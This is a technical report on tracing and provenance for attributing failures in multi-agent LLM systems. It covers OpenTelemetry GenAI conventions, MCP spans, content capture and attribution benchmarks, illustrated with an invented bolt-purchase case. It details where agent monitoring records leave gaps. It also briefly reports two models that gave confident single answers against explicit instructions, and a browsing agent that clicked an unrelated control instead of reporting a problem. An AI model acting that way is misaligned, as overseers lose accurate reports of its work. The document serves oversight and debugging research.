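# Logging, tracing and provenance for finding out which AI agent caused a failure

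## What a record must show before a failure can be attributed

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, usually through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on a task by exchanging messages or handing over work. Often one agent plans and instructs the others, which search, calculate or buy. Failure attribution is the task of finding out which component of such a system caused a wrong result, and at which step.

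*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the failures that matter here as runs that finish without interruption but give an incorrect or unsatisfactory result, so no error message marks where the trouble started. Finding that place by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that proposed automating the task, three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in 184 failures, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Where an agent had used a web browser, they had to reopen each site to tell whether the page lacked the information or the agent had failed to find it.

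In an invented example, a firm buys bolts through agents. Its purchase request is for 20 boxes of 100 bolts. A planner agent asks a research agent for the supplier's price, which the research agent reads through a web tool. A buying agent then places the order with the supplier's agent, which runs outside the firm. The buying agent reports an expected cost of €240, but the supplier charges €360.

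### Why the outcome is not enough

The charge shows that the purchase failed but not where it failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test agents. Most agent benchmarks report only pass or fail, and two runs with the same result can differ in everything that led up to it.

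Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer-service worker and a simulated user plays the customer. They examined the logs of 13 agents and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could solve five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Part of that rise comes from the method, since they developed their search on tasks that almost every agent had failed. Even so, the benchmark had counted failures caused by faulty tasks against the agents, and the scores alone could not show whether the agent or the test was at fault.

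Kirgis and colleagues argue that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent, because a test has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that relies on a shortcut may not survive a small change of setting. Outcomes are even less sufficient when a purchase has already gone wrong, because the firm needs to know what to repair and whom to bill. Kirgis and colleagues have more difficulty answering the objection that reading long logs requires other language models, whose judgments are also unreliable. They reply that the reading yields a useful signal at a reasonable cost, provided that people check a sample of the labels.

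### Logs, spans, traces and provenance

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is a vendor-neutral framework for collecting this data, and its introductory guide, *Observability primer*, explains the main forms. One form is the log, a time-ordered list of events that an investigator can use to find out what happened and when. In the purchase, one line might read "price request completed, 10:02". These lines usually lack context, such as where the call came from.

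A span, the record of one operation, supplies some of that context. It contains the operation's start, end and attributes, and a pointer to the operation that called it, so the firm can see how long the web tool ran and what called it. A trace joins all the spans of one run into a tree, showing the task's route from the purchase request through the price lookup to the order.

None of this necessarily shows where the figure of €12 a box came from. That is a question of provenance, which the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. A trace may show that the research agent called the web tool and then answered "€12", even though the number came from its memory of an earlier purchase. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) identifies this gap as one reason attribution is difficult,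 since logs often keep the messages exchanged but lose the dependencies between pieces of information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced a decision from what supports it, a distinction that matters when, for example, an outdated price causes an order without justifying it.

### The record of a single step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, write the record of step $t$ as

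$$o_t = (x_t,\ y_t,\ a(t),\ \text{step id}_t,\ \text{agent id}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input that the acting component received, $y_t$ is the output it produced, and $a(t)$ is the component itself. The two identifiers specify the step's place in the run and the agent it belongs to. A component can be a whole agent or just the planning or tool-use part of one.

Simpler records leave out the input to each component. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the system assembles the input $x_t$ from the history of the run so far, the component turns $x_t$ into the output $y_t$, and the system adds both to the history before it selects the next component. What one agent sent can differ from what the next one received, because the software in between may shorten a message, attach earlier ones or insert a tool result. The dataset of Zhang and colleagues contains only outputs, and Chen and colleagues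 judged that in at least 21 percent of its 184 cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from them. Their own dataset keeps the inputs and the raw tool results, along with each run's task instruction, list of agents with their prompts and tools, and system design.

### Four explanations for one charge

Suppose the buying firm logged only its agents' outputs. The planner asks for the price of a box of bolts, and the research agent answers "€12". The planner tells the buying agent to order 20 boxes of 100, and the buying agent reports that the order has been placed at an expected €240. The supplier's agent had confirmed with only an order number. At least four explanations are consistent with both this log and the €360 charge.

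The web tool may have returned an old copy of the price page, from when a box of 100 cost €12. A box now costs €18, so 20 boxes cost €360. Or the page may have been current, listing €12 for a box of 50 and €18 for a box of 100. In that case, the research agent may have had the full purchase request and read the wrong line, or the planner may have sent it only a short question that left out the box size. Or the price may have been €12 for a box of 100, and the supplier's agent booked 30 boxes instead of 20, which also comes to €360.

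| Cause | Agents' outputs | Tool result | Research agent's input | Supplier's order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tool returned an old price | €12, 20 boxes | €12 for 100 | Box size present | 20 boxes at €18 |
| Research agent misread the page | €12, 20 boxes | €12 for 50, €18 for 100 | Box size present | 20 boxes at €18 |
| Planner dropped the unit of quantity | €12, 20 boxes | €12 for 50, €18 for 100 | Box size missing | 20 boxes at €18 |
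| Supplier's agent changed the order | €12, 20 boxes | €12 for 100 | Box size present | 30 boxes at €12 |

The outputs are the same in every row, so a log of outputs can't rule out any of the four causes. The planner's question in that log leaves out the box size, but the omission is harmless if the system passed the purchase request along with the question. Only the research agent's input would show whether it did. To blame the planner, the firm also needs the planner's own input, because the purchase request might never have stated a size.

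*BLADE* (2026) describes a run in which one agent got a correct result on a question about presidents, but a later agent misread it as "Honolulu and Quincy" and carried the mistake forward.

An old price and a changed order are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the tool result shows €12 for a box of 100 and everything the firm's own agents received and sent is identical. A date on the saved copy of the page would help. Without one, the supplier holds the evidence. Reopening the website, as Zhang and colleagues' experts did, works only if the price has not changed since.

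A cause is identifiable when the available record distinguishes it from every rival cause. Whether it does depends on which rivals are considered, and the four here may not be the only ones.

### Which step counts as decisive

Even with every record, the firm may find several mistakes and have to choose which to call the cause. The charge is what *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the final failure symptom, the mismatch at which the failure becomes observable. The mistake behind it may have occurred many steps earlier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause.

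Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Replace agent $i$'s mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the changed run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The error was decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Several errors in one run can pass this test, and Zhang and colleagues then take the earliest.

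Chen and colleagues look instead for the point of no return:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ ends in failure}\}$$

Under this definition, a mistake is not decisive if a later component is responsible for catching it. If an agent invents a fact at step $t$, and a verifier that should detect such errors lets it pass at step $t+2$, the verifier's step is decisive.

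The two definitions can identify different agents in the same run. Suppose the research agent misread the page, and the buying agent was instructed to compare the supplier's total with the expected €240 before confirming but skipped the check. Correcting the misreading would have prevented the surprise, so the counterfactual test identifies the research agent. The purchase was recoverable until the buying agent skipped its check, so the point-of-no-return definition identifies the buying agent. The second answer is probably more useful to someone who designs controls, but it draws attention away from a misreading that the firm would want to fix anyway. It also requires a record of who had to check what, which is in the agents' instructions and may not appear in their messages.

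Both definitions assume that exactly one component acts at each step, which is untrue of agents that work in parallel. They also assume that one step deserves the blame. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. Nine of the 14 contained several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive error. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Five involved poor coordination. In one of these five, blaming only one agent would be arbitrary, because a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

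Ma and colleagues treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by editing the suspected message or plan, rerunning the system from that point and checking whether the failure goes away. These reruns confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of their hypotheses. They also found that several different edits could each repair the same run. An order with another firm is harder to replay because the supplier's agent would have to take part.

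### Detecting, locating and abstaining

Detecting that a run failed, locating where the failure began, and knowing whether the record supports any single answer require different evidence. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measures these three tasks separately. In its generated runs, a chain of components has to update one particular data record, such as an order. The generator plants a reference to the wrong data record at some early component. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and updates the wrong data record. That update produces no error message, but a final check finds the mismatch.

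A final status is usually enough to detect a failure, as the €360 charge is in the bolts example. To locate the origin, the record must contain the faulty decision and link it to the agent that made it and the information it was based on. When the five language models in the study were given traces containing only names, statuses and the order of calls, they recognised most failures but almost never found the origin.

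For the remaining task, Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs with different planted origins and exactly the same visible record. If $P(\tau)$ stands for everything an investigator can see of a run, and $\omega$ for its true origin, each pair satisfies

$$P(\tau_a) = P(\tau_b), \qquad \omega_a \neq \omega_b$$

If runs with different origins of failure leave the same record, no method can tell them apart from that record. The correct response is that the evidence is insufficient, and an answer that happens to match the true origin is still a guess. When the shared record was sparse, none of the five models tested named a single origin. When it was detailed, two of them named one every time, against explicit instructions. These rates may not carry over to working systems, because the runs are synthetic and nearly all contain the same kind of fault, but the limit on what identical records can show applies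 to any system.

The same is true of the bolts. If the firm has a complete trace of its own agents but no date on the saved price page, it can clear the planner and the research agent, but it cannot tell whether the cause was an old price or a changed order. The supplier's order record would show which it was. More records would not help in the case where the supervising agent and the browsing agent both made mistakes, because everything they did is already known. That case lacks a rule for deciding which of them was responsible.

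## How agent runs are traced: tools and the OpenTelemetry conventions

The bolt-buying firm can consult a trace only if software recorded one while its agents were working. Developers call this software instrumentation. It may come with the agents' framework or as a separate library, or the firm's developers may write it themselves. Adding it can take little work. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database company Greptime, includes an example where one line of Python makes every call to OpenAI's models produce a span.

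### How a trace is made

When the purchase request arrives, the instrumentation generates a trace identifier, a long random number that every span of this run will contain. It then opens a span for the whole run, gives it its own identifier and records the start time. This first span has no parent, so it is the root of the tree.

Next, the planner starts work and calls the research agent. For each of these operations, the instrumentation opens another span with the same trace identifier, a new span identifier and the identifier of the calling span. The research agent's span is the parent of the web lookup's span. Within one program, the instrumentation keeps track of the current span. When the work moves to another program, the caller has to send the identifiers with its request. If it doesn't, the receiving program starts a new trace with no link to the first.

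When an operation ends, the instrumentation adds the end time, the remaining attributes and, if the operation failed, an error type. It then passes the span to an exporter, which sends it to a store, usually through the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP). The store receives separate spans, possibly out of order, and assembles the tree from their identifiers.

Because each span points to its parent, some lost spans are easier to notice than others. If the research agent's span is lost, the web lookup's span still points to it, so an investigator can tell that a span is missing. If the web lookup's span is lost, no other span points to it and the tree looks complete.

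The pointers also record only which operation called which. The planner called both the research agent and the buying agent, so their spans are both children of the planner's span. No pointer connects the price the research agent found to the order the buying agent placed, although the price was passed to the buying agent.

### Where to capture a run

A firm can record what its agents do from inside the agent framework, at a proxy between the agents and the model, at a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or from the operating system and network.

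| Capture point | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Agent names, which agent called which, tool names | Anything done outside the framework |
| Proxy in front of the model | The request the model received and its response | The tool's own work, and how the framework assembled the request |
| Tool gateway | Tool arguments and raw results | Model inputs, and tools that bypass the gateway |
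| Operating system or network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The agent and step behind each event, and usually the content of encrypted connections |

The framework is the natural place to start, because it is the only place where instrumentation can link a model call to "research agent". But the framework also assembles each agent's input, so a bug that drops part of a message could also affect its record of that message. A proxy that records model requests supplies a second copy. If the tool gateway recorded the full price page and the proxy recorded a shortened one in the next model request, the software between them removed the rest.

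Proxies can also leave gaps in the record, because some model services store the conversation on their own servers and the agent then sends only the newest message. A proxy in front of such a service does not capture the model's complete input.

Some tools also run outside the firm's systems. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's register of attribute names for generative AI, distinguishes functions, which the client application executes, from extensions, which run on the agent's side and call outside services directly. If the research agent is a remote service with built-in web search, its searches don't pass through the firm's tool gateway.

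Operating-system records are the coarsest, but they don't depend on the agent software reporting its own actions. Suppose the research agent writes a short script that downloads the price page. The framework may record only that the agent ran a script, while the operating system's records can show that the script connected to the supplier's website. Someone then has to match that connection to a step in the trace, normally by time, which is unreliable when several agents run at once.

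### The operations that OpenTelemetry defines

Data from different suppliers' instrumentation is hard to compare if one library names a field "model" and another names it "llm_name". Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for such fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, treats agreeing on these as a separate problem from moving the data. Two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what counts as a model call.

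The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI give each span an operation name. These are the main ones, applied to the purchase:

| Operation | What the span covers | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| `chat`, `text_completion`, `generate_content` | One call to a model | The research agent's model reads the page and answers "€12" |
| `create_agent` | Creating an agent, usually on a remote service | Setting up a hosted research agent |
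| `invoke_agent` | Asking an agent to do a task | The planner calls the research agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | Running a named workflow | The whole purchase |
| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | The web tool fetches the price page |
| `retrieval` | A search in a document store or search system | A search of earlier purchases |

The last row is relevant to the bolts example, where the research agent may have taken "€12" from its memory of an earlier purchase. If that memory is a searchable store and the instrumentation covers it, the search appears as a retrieval span. An investigator would then know that the agent had two possible sources for the price.

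Greptime distinguishes an agent, which chooses its own steps, from a workflow, which follows a predetermined path. OpenTelemetry's register uses "workflow" more loosely and suggests, for example, using the name of a "crew" in CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents, as the workflow name. The purchase can therefore be a workflow even though the planner decides what to do next.

The list of agent operations is still growing. In April, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) proposed a separate `plan` operation in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, arguing that planning has its own duration, errors and place in the tree. By August, Wang listed `plan` and memory operations among the agent operations. Wang also cautions that agent spans do not reveal a model's private reasoning and appear only where a framework or library produces them. A `plan` span without text would show that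 the planner spent four seconds planning, but not that it left out the box size.

### Required, recommended and opt-in fields

OpenTelemetry assigns every field a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill in required fields, and must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, for instance when the application has given the agent a name. It should normally include recommended fields, and it records opt-in fields only if the user asks for them.

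The levels below come from two OpenTelemetry documents. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers models, tools and retrieval, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents and frameworks. The table leaves out some settings and network fields.

| Span | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider | Requested model, conversation identifier, error type | Responding model, token counts, temperature, finish reason | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
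| Create agent | Operation, provider | Agent name, identifier and version, requested model, error type | Server address | Instructions |
| Invoke agent | Operation, provider | Agent name, identifier and version, conversation identifier, requested model, error type | Token counts, temperature, finish reason | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool run | Operation, and since version 1.41 the tool name | Error type | Call identifier, tool type, description | Arguments, result |
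| Retrieval | Operation | Data source, provider, requested model, error type | Server address | Query text, documents |

The OpenTelemetry conventions only recommended the tool name until version 1.41, which required it for naming the span. GitHub's *feat(semconv): update dependency open-telemetry/semantic-conventions to v1.41.1* (2026) reproduces the release notes that list this change.

Some fields outside the opt-in column are useful in an investigation. The finish reason shows why a model stopped writing. If it is "length", the model reached its output limit, and the lost end of the research agent's answer may have contained the words "for a box of 50". The requested and responding models can also differ, because a general model name may refer to a particular dated version.

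The provider field can be wrong because the instrumentation infers its value. Many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a library built for OpenAI may enter "openai" for a model that another company runs. OpenTelemetry advises checking the model names and server address as well.

The conversation identifier links messages from the same session, which may extend over several traces. Instrumentation should fill it in when the framework or the model service manages the conversation. It is optional when the developer's own code manages the history. If the firm's developers left it out, and the planner asked about the price on Monday and ordered on Tuesday, the standard fields might not connect the two runs.

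A span has an error type only if its operation ended in an error. No operation in the bolts example did, so every span looks successful.

### Local agents and remote agents

OpenTelemetry marks each span with a kind. A client span covers a request to something that normally runs elsewhere, while an internal span covers work inside the same program. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's agent conventions had one `invoke_agent` span and let the instrumentation set the kind. Version 1.41 split it into a client span for remote services, such as AWS Bedrock Agents, and an internal span for agents that run in the caller's own process, such as those built with LangChain or CrewAI.

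Investigators can use this distinction to work out where the rest of the evidence should be. An internal span ought to have the agent's model calls and tool runs beneath it, because the same instrumentation can record them. If it has none, part of the record is probably missing. A client span normally has nothing beneath it, because the remote agent did its work on someone else's computers. In the purchase example, the planner, the research agent and the buying agent would have internal spans, and the call to the supplier's agent would have a client span.

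The split also removed the response identifier, the responding model and the finish reason from the client form, according to the release notes on GitHub. The caller of a remote agent can still record which model it asked for, but no longer has a standard field on that span for the model that answered. A single field could have been misleading anyway, because a remote agent may use several models for one task.

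The notes and the conventions differ on some details. The notes exclude token counts from the internal form, but OpenTelemetry still lists them there as recommended. It also still lists the finish reason for the client form. An investigator should expect differences between libraries and look for token counts on the model-call spans, where the notes and the conventions do not conflict.

### Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

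Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP client on the agent's side calls tools that an MCP server provides. To fetch the price page, the client sends the server a message with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments.

Ordinary instrumentation on each side tends to produce two unconnected traces, one of the agent's request and one of the tool's work. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39 to deal with this. According to Greptime, the client and the server each record a span, and the server's span becomes a child of the client's if the client passes on its trace context. The purchase trace then continues into the web tool. If the tool has spans for the relevant steps, the trace can show, for example, that the tool spent its time reading a saved copy instead of contacting the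 supplier's site.

MCP spans also have fields that generic spans lack, including the method, session identifier and protocol version, and they can record the request number. If the trace context is lost but the client and server both recorded the session identifier and request number, an investigator can still match their spans by hand.

A single tool call may thus appear as a client span and a server span with the same name. If the buying agent had placed its order through an MCP tool, someone counting spans might think it had placed two orders. Under the conventions, if other instrumentation has already opened an `execute_tool` span for the call, the MCP instrumentation should add its fields to that span instead of creating another duplicate.

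### Content capture

By default, a trace that follows these conventions contains almost none of the text that passed between the agents. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often sensitive and large. Tool call arguments and results are also opt-in, as are retrieval queries and documents.

OpenTelemetry's early draft, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to record prompts and completions by default, as long as users could turn this off. Under the newer rule, users have to turn recording on, which many libraries let them do with the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. The firm has to set it before the run because it can't recover text that the instrumentation didn't record.

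A firm that opts in can put the text directly on the spans, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or keep the text in separate storage with its own access rules and put only a reference on the span. Greptime claims that most teams end up using separate storage in production, but it gives no figures and sells a database that can store the text. Separate storage adds a new way to lose evidence, because the text may be deleted while the trace still refers to it.

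The conventions also define an event, `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`, that stores the text of a model call independently of the trace. Wang notes that some programming languages don't support such events yet, so a system whose agents are written in different languages might record them for only some agents.

Opting in doesn't guarantee a complete copy. Instrumentation may let users filter or shorten messages. The field for a tool's result applies only when the tool succeeded, so a failed lookup may leave just an error type. For retrieved documents, the conventions recommend recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, neither of which includes the document's text. If the research agent found "€12" in the record of an old purchase, the trace might identify that record without preserving its contents at the time.

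### The purchase as a span tree

With default fields, the trace of the purchase might look like this. The durations and token counts are invented. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

```
invoke_workflow purchasing                       41 s
└─ invoke_agent planner (internal)               41 s
   ├─ chat model-A (client)                      in 1,150 tokens, out 40
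   ├─ invoke_agent research (internal)           12 s
   │  ├─ chat model-A (client)                   in 310, out 30
   │  ├─ execute_tool read_page (internal)       1 s, no error
   │  └─ chat model-A (client)                   in 920, out 12
   ├─ chat model-A (client)                      in 1,230, out 45
   └─ invoke_agent buying (internal)             20 s
      ├─ chat model-A (client)                   in 290, out 35
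      ├─ invoke_agent supplier-orders (client)   6 s, no error
      └─ chat model-A (client)                   in 340, out 30
```

The tree shows that the research agent called the web tool before it answered and that the buying agent contacted the supplier's agent once. It doesn't include the €12 or the 20 boxes, which the plain log of outputs did, and it leaves open the same four explanations as that log. Zhu and Pu tested models on similar traces, made up of names, statuses and call order, and the models almost never found the origin of a failure.

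The token counts suggest that the tool probably did return something. The research agent's second model call had 610 more input tokens than its first. About 30 of them could be the model's own earlier output, and the rest fit a web page of moderate length. If the firm still has the purchase request and it is 600 tokens long, the research agent's first call cannot have contained all of it, because that call had only 310 input tokens. The call may still have contained a summary that mentioned boxes of 100.

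With content capture on, the trace of the same run might include the following text. The planner's question caused the failure because it left out the box size.

```
invoke_workflow purchasing
└─ invoke_agent planner (internal)
   ├─ chat model-A (client)
   │     input:      purchase request for 20 boxes of 100 bolts
   │     output:     call research, "Price of a box of bolts?"
   ├─ invoke_agent research (internal)
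   │  ├─ chat model-A (client)
   │  │     input:   "Price of a box of bolts?"
   │  │     output:  call read_page
   │  ├─ execute_tool read_page (internal)
   │  │     arguments: address of the supplier's price page
   │  │     result:  "Box of 50: €12. Box of 100: €18."
   │  └─ chat model-A (client)
   │        input:   the question and the page
   │        output:  "€12"
   ├─ chat model-A (client)
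   │     input:      purchase request and "€12"
   │     output:     call buying, "Order 20 boxes of 100"
   └─ invoke_agent buying (internal)
      ├─ chat model-A (client)
      │     output:  call supplier-orders
      ├─ invoke_agent supplier-orders (client)
      │     input:   "20 boxes of 100 bolts"
      │     output:  an order number
      └─ chat model-A (client)
            output:  "Order placed, expected cost €240"
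```

The firm can now follow the box size through the trace. The size was in the planner's input but missing from the question to the research agent, so that agent was never told which size the firm wanted. The tool returned a page that listed two sizes and gave the right price for a box of 100. A strict investigator might still fault the research agent for reporting one price when the page showed two.

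Content capture does not record what happens inside the supplier's system, so the call to the supplier's agent would look the same in this trace if that agent had booked 30 boxes.

### Observability tools and OpenInference

Observability tools help developers inspect running software, and they differ in which part of that work they do. TrueFoundry, for which Wang writes, sells an AI gateway that sits between applications and models. The gateway exports traces and metrics over OTLP, using OpenTelemetry's field names alongside TrueFoundry's own extensions. Wang advises users to check how well the gateway matches OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are still changing.

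In Greptime's demonstration, the database GreptimeDB receives traces, metrics and logs over OTLP and stores them together. Developers can then query it for, say, the token use of the most demanding model calls.

Honeycomb, a telemetry store, has a view called Agent Timeline that recognises each operation by its standard span name. For telemetry that uses other names, Honeycomb's documentation describes a processor that renames fields before they reach the store. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already uses many OpenTelemetry names, and the processor can convert fields that do not conform. After renaming, the stored trace is no longer an exact copy of what the agent software produced, so an investigator may also need the renaming rules.

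Honeycomb's documentation also recommends passing the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span, so that a person scanning a long run can spot the problem at a higher level. This makes attribution harder, because the research agent's span would show an error even when only its web tool had failed. It is better to start reading at the lowest span with an error, although that span may not be the cause either.

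OpenInference, maintained by Arize AI, is another set of conventions for AI traces. It uses OpenTelemetry's spans and protocol but has its own field names. Each span has a kind, such as agent, tool, retriever or LLM (large language model), which is roughly equivalent to OpenTelemetry's operation name. The more important difference is that OpenInference instrumentation normally records inputs and outputs by default, unless the developer hides them. Its format for retrieved documents also includes a field for their text. Two firms that both use "OpenTelemetry tracing" may therefore have very different evidence after the same failure.

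### Versions and current status

The conventions have changed with almost every recent release.

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Combined message fields replace one event per message, and the provider name replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Event for evaluation results, more detail on tools, guidance on client and internal agent spans |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
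| 1.40 | Retrieval span, agent version, counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow`, separate client and internal agent spans, count of reasoning tokens, compulsory tool name |
| 1.42 | Definitions move to a separate repository |

The GitHub release notes confirm the entries for versions 1.39 to 1.41, but those for 1.37 and 1.38 rely on Greptime's account. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and attributes it to version 1.42. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the definitions now have their own repository, which OpenTelemetry had set up by late May.

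OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a new repository in June 2026 but almost certainly did not stabilize them then. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, claimed on June 22 that it had, but OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support this. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed their status as "Development" and said OpenTelemetry would update the transition plan before marking them as stable. The notice of the move announces no change of status. Wang found the new repository still marked "Development" in August, with no official release as of August 21. Shah's article also relies on the field `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated.

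The conventions can be used while their status is "Development", but names can change, and old names stay in use. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation should keep producing version 1.36, or whatever earlier version it already used, unless the user sets an environment variable to switch to the latest. In the bolt-buying firm, the planner's library might therefore label the provider `gen_ai.system` and count `prompt_tokens`, while the research agent's newer library uses `gen_ai.provider.name` and `input_tokens`. A search for only the new names would find the research agent's model calls but miss the planner's, so it could look as though the planner had never called a model.

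## How much accuracy is lost when parts of the record are missing

The purchase example shows that a missing field can hide a cause, but it is one invented run, so it can't be used to estimate how much missing fields matter in general. To estimate that, researchers take failed runs whose causes they know, delete part of each record and count how often a language model still identifies the right agent and step. Two experiments from 2026 did this systematically. Chen and colleagues collected failures that agents had produced on their own, aiming to improve on Who&When, an earlier dataset that contains only what the agents wrote. Zhu and Pu planted faults in generated runs.

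### Who&When and its ceiling

Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other system, Magentic-One, accounts for 58 of the failures. It is a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web or read files. Each case contains the question, the log of outputs and a label. The algorithm-built cases also include the agents' instructions and tools.

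Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of reading these logs, mostly with GPT-4o. Their best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. On the algorithm-built cases, a model given the whole log at once was worse at finding the step than random guessing, even when it was also given the correct answer to the question (12.5 against 19.1 percent).

Newer models do much better on the same logs. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on them in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Without knowing the correct answer, the model found the step that caused the failure in 46.4 percent of the algorithm-built cases. It found the step in only 22.4 percent of the Magentic-One logs, which have up to 130 steps, compared with at most ten in the algorithm-built ones.

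There is probably a limit to how accurate attribution from these logs can be. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the 184 cases, or about 39, from outputs. The labels for those cases may still be right, because the people who wrote them could reopen websites to check, which a model with only the log can't do. If the estimate is correct, a method that answered only when the log supported an answer would score at most 79 percent, and anything above that would be luck. However, the estimate is the judgment of one team, which was arguing for its own dataset.

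### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues' dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of the failures, Magentic-One produced 91, and SWE-Agent produced 44. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool-use parts count as separate components. A proxy between the agents and the model saved every model request and response, and any tool results it could observe.

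Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chen and colleagues do not say how many traces more than one person labelled at that stage. The three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Because the experts disagreed about some steps even with the full record, a model whose answer differs from the final label may have picked a step that one of them would have defended.

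Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o four versions of each record. One was complete, one lacked the inputs, one lacked the metadata, and one lacked both. The inputs are everything the system sent to a component at each step. The metadata covers the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. GPT-4o either read the whole record at once or worked as an agent that looked through the outputs and opened selected steps. In each case it also had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

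| Record | Agent, read at once | Step, read at once | Agent, agentic reader | Step, agentic reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without inputs and metadata | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76 percent. This is a relative gain over the poorest record:

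$$\frac{0.30 - 0.17}{0.17} \approx 0.76, \qquad 0.30 - 0.17 = 0.13$$

The agentic reader found about 67 of the 220 decisive steps with the full trace and about 37 with the poorest one, a difference of 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also mistakenly call the 76 percent relative gain an "accuracy drop"; losing 13 points from 30 is a drop of about 43 percent. The full trace improved accuracy in naming the agent by 12 points, or 22 percent in relative terms.

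Inputs and metadata partly duplicate each other. The agentic reader's step accuracy fell by 7 points without the metadata, 11 without the inputs, and only 13 without both. An agent's input usually includes the task instruction, so a record with only the inputs or only the metadata often still contains some of the missing information.

Part of the loss probably comes from the point-of-no-return definition, because the metadata includes the agents' instructions, which show who had to check what. Missing metadata might matter less under Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual definition.

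Even with the full trace, about 70 percent of the decisive steps went unidentified. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 52 percent when the decisive step was in the last third of the run and 8 percent when it was in the first third, where that system's failures tend to begin. Rerunning the system from a suspected step and checking whether the next few steps improved raised average step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

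### The same evidence in a different layout

These losses depend on which model reads the record. Bakish and colleagues took the algorithm-built logs from Who&When and grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding or removing any evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy rose from 20.6 to 48.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8 to 45.2 percent. The stronger Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already infer the grouping from the raw log.

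For two of the three models, then, changing the layout improved accuracy about twice as much as adding the inputs and metadata did for GPT-4o in TraceElephant. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a low score doesn't prove that evidence is missing. GPT-4o is also older than the models a firm would use today. A better model might need the inputs less, or might make more use of them.

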